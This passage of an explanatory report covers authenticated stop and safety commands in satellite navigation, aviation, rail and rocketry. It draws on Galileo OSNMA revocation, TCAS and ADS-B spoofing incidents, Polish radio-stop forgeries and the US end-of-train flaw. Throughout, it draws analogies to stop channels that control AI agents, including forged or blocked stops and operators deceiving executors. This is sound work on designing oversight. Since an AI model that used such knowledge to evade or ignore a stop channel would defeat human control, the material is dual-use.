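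If Galileo revokes its public key in an emergency, the satellites broadcast "Don't use" for at least two hours, along with a replacement key and the root of a new TESLA chain signed with it. Receivers must not authenticate navigation data during that time. The service then resumes, but the satellites keep announcing the revocation for at least another 22 hours so that receivers that were briefly switched off can still learn of it. Revoking only a TESLA chain follows much the same timetable but leaves the public key in place.

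A receiver that was off for a week would miss the announcement. When it came back on, the new signature would not match its old public key, and it would need the new one. The satellites broadcast the current public key for half an hour every six hours, so the receiver could get it without the internet, though it might have to wait several hours.

These timings come from the 2022 specification. A revised version has been in force since October 2023, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo OSNMA in force Reference Documents*.

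The "Don't use" status is a kind of stop command, and anyone who could forge it could switch off authentication across a wide area. Receivers must therefore verify the status before acting on it, and the signature on the root key covers it. For more serious problems, Galileo can send an alert message that tells receivers to stop using OSNMA and directs their users to the Service Centre for instructions. Receivers check the alert against the Merkle tree, so Galileo can still send a trustworthy alert if somebody has stolen the private key that signs the roots. A stopping authority might want something similar, so that it could tell executors to ignore its ordinary commands if its signing key were stolen.

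People may be notified of an emergency much later than their receivers are. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) promises a public notice at least 48 hours before a planned change, but notice of an unplanned one may come up to 30 hours afterward. A company that relied on these notices could go more than a day without knowing why its receivers had stopped authenticating.

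Replacing the tree takes far longer. The Service Centre will publish the new top value at least two years in advance, and the satellites will broadcast notice of the change for 48 hours when it happens. Any receiver that still lacks the new value must get it online. The official list of notices covers emergency withdrawals of public keys and chains but not of the tree, so if the tree became untrustworthy, Galileo would probably have to rely on the alert and ask everyone to return to the website.

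Galileo publicly rehearsed some of these procedures. On 13 December 2023 it held an exercise in revoking a public key, and a receiver in Madrid recorded the broadcasts. The recording, *Galileo INAV data for OSNMA public key revocation exercise in December 2023* (2024), is publicly available, and developers can use it to check whether their own software would have handled the revocation. A second recording, *Galileo INAV data for OSNMA chain renewal test in July 2025* (2025), covers a test on 8 July 2025, 16 days before the service became operational. The recordings contain what the satellites sent, but they don't show how many commercial receivers followed the changes correctly.

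The public key first changed in regular service soon afterwards. Simon, who manages OSNMA at EUSPA, lists a second key as valid from 10 December 2025, replacing one in use since January 2024.

### What the service promises

The European Union has committed to minimum performance levels for Galileo. In at least 95% of 30-second periods over a year, a user anywhere in the world should be able to receive fresh authentication data for at least four satellites, enough to calculate a position. If Galileo only just met this target, the remaining 5% would average 72 minutes a day. Users should be able to receive fresh data for all the satellites in view in 80% of ten-minute periods. Receivers with less accurate clocks use slower MACs, which should cover four satellites in 95% of four-minute periods.

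These targets include outages but exclude anything outside Galileo's control, such as interference, buildings that block the signal and faults in the receiver. A receiver on a city street could therefore perform considerably worse than the targets.

Starting up takes longer, by an amount that depends on which keys the receiver has already stored. According to modelled times in the service definition, 95% of starts should produce a first authenticated position within 130 seconds if the receiver has a current public key and a verified root key, or within 300 seconds if it has only the public key. A receiver with neither may have to wait up to six hours for the satellites to repeat the public key, unless it can download the key over the internet. A stop channel that used the same method would need to send its keys well before any emergency.

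New trucks and buses are an early test of the service. Since December 2025, all newly registered ones in the EU must have a smart tachograph, a device that records drivers' working time, with OSNMA built in. The driver or the haulage company that owns the receiver may have a motive to deceive it. Similarly, an operator who does not want to stop would have a motive to deceive an executor under its control.

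### What OSNMA leaves unprotected

OSNMA authenticates the data in the signal but not the signal's arrival time. A receiver needs both to calculate its position, because it works out distances from arrival times. If genuine data arrive late, the MAC is still correct, but the distance is wrong. This resembles the replay problem with signed stop commands, but here even a very short delay matters. The service definition therefore promises only to make spoofing easier to detect, and leaves manufacturers responsible for the security of the final position. The EU has no plans to certify their receivers.

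Jamming also still works, because cryptography cannot make a weak signal stronger. Suspected jamming affected dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands and nearby airspace on 9 November 2026 (Noëth, 2026, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*). During such an incident, a receiver that refuses unauthenticated data has no position, while one that falls back on it can be spoofed again. OSNMA's designers leave that choice to the manufacturer. A stop channel presents the same choice, because anyone who can block genuine commands can make an agent miss a stop command without forging anything.

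The EU also restricts OSNMA to "non-safety critical purposes" unless certified or otherwise legally approved systems complement it. This excludes any use where a failure could injure someone, so an agent in charge of heavy machinery could not rely on OSNMA alone for its position or the time. The restriction is sensible for a service with a 95% target, but it means OSNMA does not yet solve the aviation problem that makes spoofing worrying.

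### Authenticating the signal as well as the data

Galileo's next step is the Signal Authentication Service, which will help receivers check the distance measurement itself. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* explains that Galileo will encrypt the code pattern of a separate signal so that outsiders cannot produce it in advance. The Service Centre will publish pieces of the expected pattern online, encrypted with TESLA keys that the satellites have not yet revealed. A receiver can download these files early and store the signal as it arrives. Once the satellites reveal the key, the receiver decrypts the expected pattern, compares it with the stored signal and measures the distance.

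The receiver again needs no permanent secrets, and the answer again comes late. But the receiver must occasionally connect to the internet to collect the files, which OSNMA receivers mostly don't need to do.

The Galileo programme began internal tests on some of its satellites on 3 December 2025. It aimed to encrypt the signal on all but three early satellites during 2026, and said it would publish the technical documents that receiver manufacturers need. A further service, planned for the second generation of satellites, will authenticate data and distance on the open signals. Only the restricted government service offers authentication in real time, and its receivers have to protect secret keys and pass certification.

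GPS matters more for aircraft, because the positions that airliners broadcast come from GPS alone. The United States has designed a scheme called Chimera to protect both the data and the distance measurement on a newer civilian signal. An experimental satellite launched in August 2025 carries it for testing. Galileo's operators also plan to send authentication data for the older GPS signal that most receivers use. A receiver that picked up both systems could then check GPS data without changes to the GPS satellites. This check would detect false orbit data but not a false arrival time, and airliners would still need new, certified receivers to use it.

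## Why can aircraft transponders and collision warnings still be deceived?

Authenticated satellite navigation would let a crew trust their own position data, but air traffic controllers and other crews would still learn that position from radio messages that carry no proof of who sent them.

Most airliners use ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), which regularly broadcasts their identity, altitude, speed and satellite-derived position without needing a request. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, explains that controllers use these broadcasts to track flights, and suitably equipped aircraft use them to help avoid one another.

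TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, is the last safeguard when two aircraft have come too close. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, and their transponders reply automatically. TCAS calculates each aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes and reads its altitude from the reply. It first issues a traffic advisory, a warning that another aircraft is near. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. Pilots must obey a resolution advisory at once, even if a controller has told them to do the opposite, and controllers cannot override it.

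Obeying TCAS instantly saves lives when the other aircraft is real, but it also means that a false reply can make an airliner manoeuvre suddenly. Sudden avoidance manoeuvres have injured passengers and crew. Longo, Ratto and colleagues write in *Unknown Target*, a paper for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, that TCAS was designed for safety and reliability rather than security. Its messages have no authentication or encryption, and neither do ADS-B broadcasts. TCAS also has to work with every aircraft that might pose a collision risk, including old ones whose transponders report an altitude but no unique identity. If it ignored aircraft whose identity could not be verified, it would ignore some real ones.

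### The forged ground station

On 21 January 2025, CISA (2025), the cybersecurity agency of the US Department of Homeland Security, released an advisory about two flaws in TCAS II, the version of the collision warning system that international standards require. Researchers from the University of Genoa, Italy's Centre for High Defence Studies and the Swiss defence agency armasuisse had reported the flaws.

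One flaw lets an attacker make nonexistent aircraft appear on a cockpit display and possibly trigger resolution advisories. CISA's advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, rates the flaw's severity at 6.1 out of 10 and says no mitigation is available.

The other vulnerability affects aircraft with older transponders and scores 8.2. An attacker who impersonates a ground station can set TCAS to its lowest sensitivity, which switches off resolution advisories. The command is a legitimate part of the system, and OPSGROUP, the flight operations network, says it was meant to reduce nuisance alerts at some airports. The older transponders do not check who is sending it.

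This is the closest parallel in aviation to a forged stop command. The message requests something the receiver is built to do, and the sender needs no permission. The aircraft keeps flying normally but loses a protection the crew may need later. A forged command that shut down an AI agent guarding a network could do similar harm, because the network would keep running without that protection.

Unlike the false aircraft problem, this flaw can be fixed completely if airlines replace TCAS II with its successor, ACAS X, or upgrade the transponder to a newer standard. CISA reached that conclusion after consulting the researchers and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

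CISA thought both flaws "unlikely to be exploited outside of a lab setting" and knew of no public case of anyone exploiting them. It also said nobody could exploit them remotely, although an attacker within radio range would not have to board the aircraft. The advisory's text describes both attacks as highly complex, but its score for the forged ground station rates the complexity as low.

In August 2026, CISA (2026) released an advisory on another aviation system, the text link that controllers use to send instructions to pilots. INCIBE-CERT's *CVE-2025-71409* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government catalogue of security flaws, explains that missing authentication lets a rogue ground station send misleading clearances. The advisory again calls exploitation outside a laboratory unlikely, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-71412* (2026).

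### Phantom aircraft over Washington

On 1 March 2025, less than six weeks after the TCAS advisory, crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington began receiving warnings about aircraft that nobody could see. The airport was already under scrutiny because an airliner and an Army helicopter had collided nearby on 29 January, killing 67 people.

Longo and colleagues reconstructed the morning from radio recordings and public ADS-B data. They identified ten affected aircraft over slightly more than three hours. Eight received resolution advisories, and three of those broke off their landings. The other two received only traffic advisories. The resolution advisories told crews to descend, although at least two of the aircraft were only about 1,200 feet up. OPSGROUP reports that the crews followed the correct procedures and that no aircraft came too close to another.

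Other counts differ slightly. Air Freight News reported twelve or more affected flights. Pilots don't have to report traffic advisories, and aircraft don't broadcast them, so a reconstruction from public data could easily miss a few.

At a Senate hearing on 27 March, Senator Ted Cruz blamed the Secret Service and the Navy, saying they had been testing counter-drone equipment in the radio band that TCAS uses, although the FAA had warned them against it (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns*). The acting head of the FAA confirmed this account, saying, "Yes, sir, that is correct" (DroneXL, 2025).

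According to an April letter from two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), based on FAA briefings, the FAA analysed the radio signals and traced the alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the system on condition that the Secret Service kept to a set radio band and used filters to prevent interference. The FAA said the Secret Service broke those conditions and switched the system on without giving notice.

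FLYING reported that the Secret Service denied testing any drone system in the capital region that day. The denial and the FAA's finding could both be true if the system was in operational use rather than being tested. House members asked in their letter which was the case.

### Finding the transmitter

Longo and colleagues first considered more ordinary explanations. A fault in the aircraft seemed very unlikely, because the affected planes came from two manufacturers, had been built over a 17-year span and all behaved in the same way. A real intruder was also hard to believe, because no pilot saw one despite good visibility and controllers had no unexplained aircraft on radar. The phantom also stayed at almost exactly the same altitude, which suggested a fixed setting in a transmitter. Aireon, a company that tracks aircraft from space, was more cautious. It concluded that the data were inconclusive,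 but that a ground transmitter used for testing or spoofing was possible.

The aircraft had recorded useful evidence about the source. When an aircraft receives a resolution advisory, it broadcasts a notice of it. The eight aircraft had sent 110 of these notices, which in this case included the apparent distance and direction of the threat. Longo and colleagues assigned a weight to each of a large set of possible transmitter positions on a map. With every notice, they raised the weights of positions that fitted the evidence and lowered the rest, until the most likely positions clustered together.

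The best estimate was about 890 metres from the centre of P-56B, a small area of restricted airspace where the Secret Service may legally use equipment against drones. The paper gives the restricted area a likelihood of 94.1%, which is easy to misread. The figure is a ratio:

*relative likelihood = average probability density around P-56B ÷ average probability density around the best estimate*

The two circles are the same size. If the circle around the best estimate had a 10% chance of containing the transmitter, the circle around P-56B would have about a 9.4% chance. The restricted area therefore fits the evidence nearly as well as the best estimate does, but the paper does not show a 94% chance that the transmitter was there.

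The method had narrowed the search to about 4.3 square kilometres within 40 minutes of the first alert, after only two aircraft had met the phantom. That would have been useful during an incident that lasted three hours, but the area is a 33% confidence region. Even if the model is right, the transmitter had about two chances in three of being outside it.

In simulations of the kind of attack that best matched the Washington data, half of the estimates fell within 855 metres of the true source. The Washington estimate may well be less accurate, because about a third of the real direction readings were outliers, compared with a tenth in the simulations. The method also assumes a single, stationary transmitter. In simulations with moving transmitters, the search area was about 30 times larger, so a user would probably notice that the assumption was wrong.

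Longo and colleagues also reproduced the false replies in a shielded enclosure, which showed that a ground transmitter could have caused the alerts but did not prove that one did so deliberately. They call their evidence of a cyberattack "compelling" but accept that locating a transmitter does not identify who ran it or why. A foreign government could have placed a transmitter near the restricted area to throw suspicion on American agencies. The FAA's explanation is simpler and is consistent with the estimated location.

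GAO wrote in July 2026 that there had been no reports of successful cyberattacks on aircraft electronics. Whether the Washington case counts as one depends on intent, which the public evidence does not settle. The pilots could not judge intent either, and they had to obey the advisories whatever the cause. If the reconstruction is right, an effect that CISA had considered unlikely outside a laboratory happened to airliners approaching a busy airport. Longo and colleagues say CISA was updating its advisory in response.

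The researchers suggest having aircraft broadcast the details of every threat, including those that produce only a traffic advisory. Current standards have unused message types that could carry these details, and old receivers could ignore them. Controllers would then have a better chance of finding a false source while it was still transmitting, though the phantom aircraft would still appear on cockpit displays.

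### Fitting proof into a full channel

ADS-B's designers would have struggled to add ordinary authentication even if they had wanted it. A secret key shared by every aircraft would be as risky as one shared by every Galileo receiver. A typical digital signature is more than four times as long as an entire ADS-B message, and sending a signature with each message would overwhelm the radio channel, which also carries radar replies and TCAS signals.

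*CABBA* (Ngamboé, Niu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way around both problems. The researchers, from Polytechnique Montréal and aviation companies including Collins Aerospace and Bombardier, combined certificates with TESLA, the delayed-key method that Galileo uses. Each aircraft has its own chain of keys and periodically sends a signature on one of them, along with a certificate showing which aircraft the signature belongs to.

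CABBA sends most of the extra data inside the existing radio pulses. It keeps the timing of the pulses, which carries the original message, and shifts the phase of the radio wave within each pulse (the point the wave has reached in its cycle). New receivers read both the timing and the phase, while old ones read only the timing and get the same message as before. An industry standard had already defined this technique, called a phase overlay, in 2020.

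Ngamboé and colleagues tested the idea on a portable receiver used in private planes and on a certified unit used in business jets and airliners. Both correctly displayed an invented aircraft whose messages carried the extra data. The team transmitted all the ordinary types of ADS-B message that a receiver needs to display an aircraft, but left out the separate messages for keys and certificates because they expected old receivers to ignore them. Two receivers in a laboratory are a small sample, and the researchers called for tests on more equipment and then in flight.

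In estimates based on a day of real traffic near Paris, CABBA added less than 6% to the number of transmissions even in its most demanding configuration, compared with about 35% for an earlier scheme based on TESLA. CABBA would have increased the share of time that ADS-B occupied the radio channel by less than one percentage point.

Authentication has to wait for the key. If an aircraft reveals a key every *T* seconds, and a receiver misses each one with probability *p*, the average wait is roughly:

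*average wait = T ÷ 2 + T × p ÷ (1 − p)*

The wait is just under three seconds if keys are sent every five seconds and 6.4% of them are lost, as the researchers assumed for aircraft close enough to trigger a resolution advisory. TCAS gives pilots 15 to 35 seconds to act, so that delay is probably tolerable. At the edge of a large control sector, where a receiver may lose 83% of the messages, the wait rises to about 27 seconds. Ngamboé and colleagues give 14 seconds for this case, but their formula allows for no more than two lost keys in a row. Controllers there usually also have radar, which typically updates every ten seconds.

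Even before it has a certificate, a receiver can check whether two messages came from the same sender by checking whether their keys belong to the same chain. If a forger copied an airliner's identity and broadcast a false position, the receiver would detect two chains under one identity. It could then alert the controller that one of the two senders was an impostor, but it could not yet identify which one.

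### Who vouches for an aircraft?

A certificate is only useful to a receiver that trusts its issuer. *ADS-B Auth* (Moskowitz, 2026), published in March 2026, first proposed that governments vouch for aircraft. The August version, *ADS-B Authentication* (Moskowitz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), builds on CABBA, and two of CABBA's researchers co-wrote it. It is still a draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

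Under the draft, each member state of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) would run a public key infrastructure and provide certificates for its aircraft. At the start of a flight, the aircraft would sign the root of a new TESLA chain. The air traffic control provider could also sign the root to show that it had approved the flight. A receiver could then check from the broadcast alone which aircraft was sending (authentication) and whether it had permission to be there (authorization), a distinction that a stop channel also needs.

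Like CABBA, the draft uses the phase overlay, so old receivers can keep reading the ordinary messages. It saves capacity by letting one MAC cover more than one message. The overlay of slightly more than half the messages an aircraft sends in five seconds could hold the authentication data for all of them, leaving the remaining space for other data. Full certificates are too long to broadcast, so aircraft would send an extract with the essential fields. A ground station could look up the full certificate online, but an aircraft without a connection might have to store thousands of certificates in advance.

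Neither CABBA nor the IETF draft would have prevented the Washington alerts. They authenticate ADS-B broadcasts, while TCAS was reacting to what looked like replies from an old transponder. They also can't verify that a position is correct. If somebody has spoofed an aircraft's satellite navigation, the aircraft will broadcast the wrong position with a valid MAC.

### Getting states to accept one another's certificates

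An airliner may cross several countries in a day, and a receiver in each would have to be able to check its certificate. ICAO is writing common rules, which it calls a trust framework. A manual on information security is already out. The Aviation Common Certificate Policy, which sets minimum requirements for certificate issuers, was still being drafted in January 2026, and the IETF draft cites a version dated March. ICAO's working groups are also writing a manual on connecting different countries' systems.

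ICAO's *Discussion of APAC Regional Trust Framework Implementation* (2026), a working paper by Japan for an Asia-Pacific task force, compares three ways of making those connections. It covers aviation systems in general, and ADS-B would be one possible use.

| Model | How a receiver comes to trust a foreign certificate | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regional authority | A single body vouches for every state's issuer | Simple for receivers and easy to govern | Its failure affects everyone, and states are reluctant to accept it |
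| Separate national authorities | States make agreements with one another | Each state keeps control | Receivers have to handle many authorities |
| Bridge | National authorities and a shared intermediary certify one another | States keep control, and receivers have less to manage | Revocation involves both the bridge and the states |

The paper favors the bridge. Suppose a Japanese ground station receives a message from a Thai aircraft. The station trusts Japan's authority, and Japan's and Thailand's authorities have each exchanged certificates with the bridge. The station can follow that chain even if Japan and Thailand have no direct agreement.

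The advantage of a bridge grows quickly with the number of states. If *n* states each made an agreement with every other, they would need *n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2 agreements. For 20 states that is 190, whereas a bridge would need only 20 connections.

A bridge doesn't correct weak checks, so if one state gives certificates to aircraft it hasn't properly checked, receivers everywhere else will accept them. The working paper therefore calls for every national authority to meet minimum security standards. It lists several matters that ICAO's working groups have yet to settle, such as how to link one region's bridge to another's and how to reconcile national security policies. The paper was submitted only for the task force to note and discuss. States would probably be even more reluctant to accept one another's orders to stop an AI agent, since recognizing an aircraft doesn't oblige anyone to obey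 it.

Electronic passports are an encouraging precedent. Ngamboé and colleagues note that 90 countries take part in an ICAO directory of the public keys needed to check them, and they think ICAO could extend it to aircraft fairly soon. But a border officer can take a traveller aside if a passport fails its check, while a receiver in the air has only seconds to respond and may have no internet connection.

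Even the existing drafts don't fully match. The IETF proposal needs a field naming the issuer in a form that ICAO's current certificate policy does not include. The policy also calls for certificate authorities to use a longer type of signature, which would make the compact extract impractical to broadcast. People are working on these differences. In *Re*, an April 2026 message to an IETF mailing list, Moskowitz (2026) mentioned work with the FAA on standard aircraft certificates and a 30 March presentation of the ADS-B scheme to ICAO.

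### Why the old messages will remain

Ngamboé and colleagues expect writing, approving and mandating a standard to take at least five to ten years. Aircraft and their electronics last much longer, so old and new equipment will have to share a channel for many years. Moskowitz and colleagues think many modern units could be upgraded with new software. Older equipment in small private aircraft probably has its encoding built into the hardware and would need replacing. Few transmitters have a dedicated security chip to protect a private key, so the draft would let some aircraft start with keys in less secure storage.

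As long as receivers accept unauthenticated messages, a forger can pose as an aircraft with old equipment. The new scheme therefore gives limited protection until almost everyone has adopted it, which weakens the incentive to adopt it early.

Equipment installed today may also still be in use when quantum computers can break current digital signatures. According to the draft, none of the quantum-resistant signatures that the US standards agency has approved would fit in an ADS-B broadcast. Ground stations could fetch the data online instead, but Moskowitz and colleagues have no clear solution for messages between aircraft.

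The hardest decision is what a receiver should do when a message fails authentication. Under CABBA, the receiver ignores any message with a wrong MAC. This is sensible against forgers, but a software fault in a real aircraft's transmitter could also produce a wrong MAC, and the aircraft would then disappear from the display. An expired certificate or a missing key creates a similar risk if the receiver hides everything it cannot verify. Hiding a real aircraft may cause a collision, which is worse than the unnecessary manoeuvre that a phantom aircraft may cause.

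A receiver could instead show every aircraft and mark the ones it has not authenticated. A controller with radar could check the marked aircraft against it before deciding what to believe. A pilot facing a resolution advisory has no time for that, so the mark would be much less useful in the cockpit.

Moskowitz and colleagues propose a cautious start, in which equipped aircraft would send the old ADS-B messages and the new data together, and ground stations would use the authentication to detect spoofing. Once a whole region could read the new data, its aircraft might stop sending the old messages to free up the channel. They would then be invisible to any nearby aircraft whose receiver still relied on the old messages.

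## What happens when the forged message is itself a stop?

On some railways, a radio message can order a train to stop, and on rockets it can order the flight to end. An aircraft, by contrast, keeps flying after it receives a false position report or a forged command that switches off its collision advice. The railway and rocket systems are the closest physical equivalents of a stop channel for AI agents, and they vary greatly in how carefully they check who is giving the order.

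### The Polish radio-stop

Polish trains have an emergency function called radio-stop. Railway staff who notice a danger can send a signal over the railway's radio, and the trains that receive it brake to a halt. The receiver does not check who sent the signal.

On the night of 25 August 2023, somebody used the function without permission near Szczecin, in north-western Poland. More than 20 trains stopped at about 23:30, and traffic resumed at around 02:00, according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. RailFreight's *Polish rail signalling malfunction could be linked to Russian sabotage* adds that freight traffic paused as a precaution. Brussels Signal's *Polish rail traffic disrupted by rogue radio signal* (2023) reports that after the trains stopped, the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin played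 over the radio.

More false stops followed on 27 August, on the line between Warsaw and Białystok. Two days later, 25 passenger trains halted in four regions at around 1 pm, according to The Sun Daily's *Unidentified assailants use radio signals to halt Polish trains* (2023). That brought the total to more than 45 trains in four days. The railway said that passengers had been in no danger and that the 29 August trains were only slightly delayed. The Szczecin stoppage was more disruptive, lasting two and a half hours.

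Police arrested two Polish men in their twenties on 27 August, one of them reportedly a police officer. The 25 trains stopped after those arrests, so other people were probably involved. ASIS International's *Polish Pranksters or Russian Saboteurs* found that the motive had not been established. A Polish security official quoted in Security Affairs' *Poland’s authorities investigate a hacking attack on country’s railways* described the incidents as part of a wider Russian effort to destabilize the country, whose railways carry most Western military aid to Ukraine. But a prankster could have played the anthem as easily as a saboteur, and investigators could not tell from the stop signal who had sent it.

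Catching people who forge stop signals takes a lot of work. *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*, from Poland's internal security agency (ABW), describes the arrest of a man who had been stopping trains through the radio-stop system and was trying to halt another. Five bodies worked on the case, including military counterintelligence and the telecommunications regulator, whereas a receiver that authenticated the signal could have rejected it.

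The planned replacement is GSM-R, a digital radio network for railways that identifies users before connecting them. The change requires new equipment along the lines and in the locomotives. Until every train has the new radio, the railway can't switch off the old stop signal without leaving some trains with no emergency stop.

### The link between the two ends of an American freight train

An American freight train usually has a small radio device on its last car. The device measures the pressure in the brake line and reports it to the locomotive, along with whether the rear of the train is moving (Stephens, 2025, *Cybersecurity agency issues warning about end-of-train device vulnerability*). The locomotive can also order the device to apply the brakes.

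In *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (10 July 2025), CISA warned that the link between a locomotive and the device at the rear of its train has weak authentication, so the rear device cannot reliably distinguish its own locomotive's order from a forgery. A false order could stop the train suddenly or make its brakes fail. The flaw, CVE-2025-1727, scores 8.1 out of 10 on one version of the standard severity scale and 7.2 on a newer one. CISA knew of no public case of anyone exploiting it.

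The agency's advisory rates the complexity of an attack as low, but Chris Butera, a senior official there, told Cybersecurity Dive that an attacker would need physical access to rail lines, specialized equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol. He concluded that widespread attacks were unlikely without many people spread across the country. That is much less reassuring about an attack on a single train.

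The railways had long known about the problem. Neil Smith, one of the two researchers credited with finding it, says he reported it to the Department of Homeland Security in 2012. By his account, the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the trade group whose committee maintains the protocol, would acknowledge the flaw only if somebody proved it in real life. According to TechRadar's *A ticking time bomb*, nobody did because the federal railroad regulator had no dedicated test track and the AAR refused access to working sites. After the Boston Review published the findings, the AAR disputed them in Fortune. Eric Reuter, who had found the flaw independently, gave a public talk about it in 2018.

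Smith raised the matter with the agency again in 2024. He says the association's head of information security dismissed it because the devices were at the "end of life", although trains were still using them. Much of this history comes from Smith, and the association did not answer Cybersecurity Dive's questions. But Butera also said the rail industry had known of the weakness "for over a decade", which supports Smith's central complaint.

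The delay is partly technical, because the flaw is in a protocol that several manufacturers share and no one company can repair it alone. Siemens, one of those manufacturers, says that no software fix is planned and that it cannot offer countermeasures for its own products. If a railway changed only the rear devices, they would reject genuine orders from every locomotive that still used the old protocol, so the repair would cause missed stops.

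The association has instead chosen a new wireless standard. Ondas' *Association of American Railroads Selects dot16 Protocol* (2025), an announcement by the company that led the standard's development, estimates that 70,000 systems will need upgrading. Published dates for the work don't agree:

| Account | What it expects |
|---|---|
| CyberInsider, on the association's plan | Replacement begins in 2026 |
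| Smith, in Cybersecurity Dive | New systems ready in 2027 at the earliest |
| TechRadar | Full deployment not before 2027 |
| Smith, in CyberInsider | Five to seven years of work, at $7–10 billion |

The association does not appear to have published a firmer schedule since. If the new equipment is ready in 2027 and Smith is right about the duration, the old link will remain in use until sometime between 2032 and 2034. His cost estimate works out to between $100,000 and $143,000 for each of the 70,000 systems. That seems very high for a radio device, so the estimate may include much more than the equipment.

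The deaths connected with this kind of link came from a stop command that failed. In October 2018 a Union Pacific train ran away on Sherman Hill in Wyoming and crashed, killing two of the railroad's crew. The National Transportation Safety Board found that air was not flowing properly through the brake system and that the rear device failed to respond to an emergency brake command, according to the magazine Trains. Industry and federal standards also allowed a long delay between a loss of communication and a warning to the crew.

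Congress has concentrated on missed stops. A Texas congressman's bill, the *Railway Safety Act of 2026* (Nehls, 2026), proposed in May that a federal advisory committee consider checking the link more often and repeating an emergency signal until the rear device receives it. Its section on brake signals does not mention authentication. Putting missed stops first is reasonable given the record. But railroads are about to replace the equipment anyway, and it would be wasteful to make the new link more dependable without also testing that it rejects forgeries.

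### How a safety officer can destroy a rocket

Launch sites have always faced the risk that a missed stop could kill people, because a rocket that veers off course can quickly threaten those on the ground. The FAA defines a flight safety system as one that ends a flight in a controlled way to protect the public. The system may deliberately break up the rocket or only cut the engines so that the vehicle can land or abort safely.

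Traditionally, a range safety officer follows the rocket on tracking displays and sends the termination command if the rocket crosses limits that analysts set before launch. The officer belongs to the safety staff rather than the team trying to reach orbit, which matters because the people who built the rocket have strong reasons to hope it will recover. American ranges also work from a common document, the *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard*, published by the Range Safety Group, whose participants include Army, Navy and Air Force test centres, two Space Force launch sites and NASA.

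To prevent missed stops, US launch rules require a rocket's termination system to work independently of its other systems, so that a fault that sends the rocket off course does not also disable the means of stopping it. The rules also require backups for critical parts and a command signal strong enough to work in poor conditions. To prevent false stops, one of the rules, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires that switching between ground transmitters never give an unauthorized transmitter time to take control of the rocket's receiver.

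Orbital's *Antares User Manual* describes a version of the system in which the receiver uses a code stored in advance and unique to each vehicle. The manual presents this version as more secure than the standard equipment, so not every rocket has had equally strong protection.

Managing such a code is much easier than managing keys for a railway. Staff can load it while the rocket is on the ground, it is needed only until the flight ends, and a code stolen from one rocket won't work on the next. A Polish locomotive must recognize a stop from many different people over decades of service. An AI agent could be more like the rocket, because its operator could give it new keys each time it starts.

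If the ground loses track of the rocket, the officer can no longer tell whether it is still on course. Before launch, analysts work out how long the rocket could fly untracked before it might endanger the public. If tracking does not return within that time, the officer must end the flight. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires possible gaps in tracking to fit within the safety limits. It also forbids a planned gap during a planned switch between command transmitters, because the officer would be unable to see the rocket while the command link was changing.

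If the rocket instead loses the officer's signal, what happens depends on its design. Some test missiles and drones end their flight automatically. A large launch vehicle typically keeps flying, because otherwise a brief radio fault would destroy a healthy rocket, and the backups and strong signal are meant to make losing the signal unlikely. Designers of AI agents must likewise choose whether an agent stops or continues when it loses contact with its issuer.

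Some newer rockets don't use a radio command to end a flight. They carry an automated flight termination unit, which the FAA mentions in guidance in the Federal Register (2025). The unit compares the rocket's position with the limits and ends the flight by itself. An outsider has no command to forge, but the decision is only as reliable as the unit's software and position data.

### Is a false stop harmless?

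If stopping is always safe, a forged stop only wastes time, and there is little reason to authenticate stop commands. Railways worked largely on this basis for more than a century. Perez describes the 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway, under which staff warned an approaching train by placing small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop. Drivers, guards, gatekeepers and others carried the charges. If no further signal followed the explosion, the driver had to treat the silence as a danger signal.

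A simple calculation shows why obeying an unverified stop can be sensible. Let *p* be the probability that a command is genuine, *M* the harm from ignoring a genuine one and *F* the harm from obeying a false one. Obeying does less harm on average when:

*p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + M)*

If a missed stop is 1,000 times as harmful as a false one, a train should brake whenever the chance that a stop signal is genuine exceeds about one in a thousand. On that assumption, a Polish driver would have been right to stop in August 2023 even if nearly every stop signal that week was forged.

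This also makes the channel easy to abuse. A railway that cannot tell false stop signals from real ones has to obey them all, so an attacker can send false ones repeatedly. Each one may do little harm, but the delays add up. Perez cites a British train operator that recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, an average of about 19 minutes each.

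*F* is not always small either, even on a railway. Perez calls a railway stop a "networked stop", because halting one train changes what the trains around it can safely do. Passengers may also climb out on their own, as around 100 of an estimated 500 did in 2023 when a London Underground train stopped at Clapham Common with part of it still in the tunnel. British railways no longer let a passenger's alarm halt a train automatically between stations. The driver receives the alarm and can continue to a platform, where people can get off safely.

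A stopped train also has to stay stopped. In July 2013 an oil train stood on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, held partly by hand brakes and partly by air brakes. Firefighters responding to a locomotive fire shut off the locomotive's fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With no locomotive supplying air to the brakes, the pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. The shutdown was genuine, but the engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train without air pressure. Regulators responded with new rules for securing stopped trains.

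The Polish authorities' assurance that passengers were in no danger is therefore believable, but it applies only to those trains in those places. A forged brake command might not be as harmless to a heavy American freight train, since CISA lists brake failure among the possible results.

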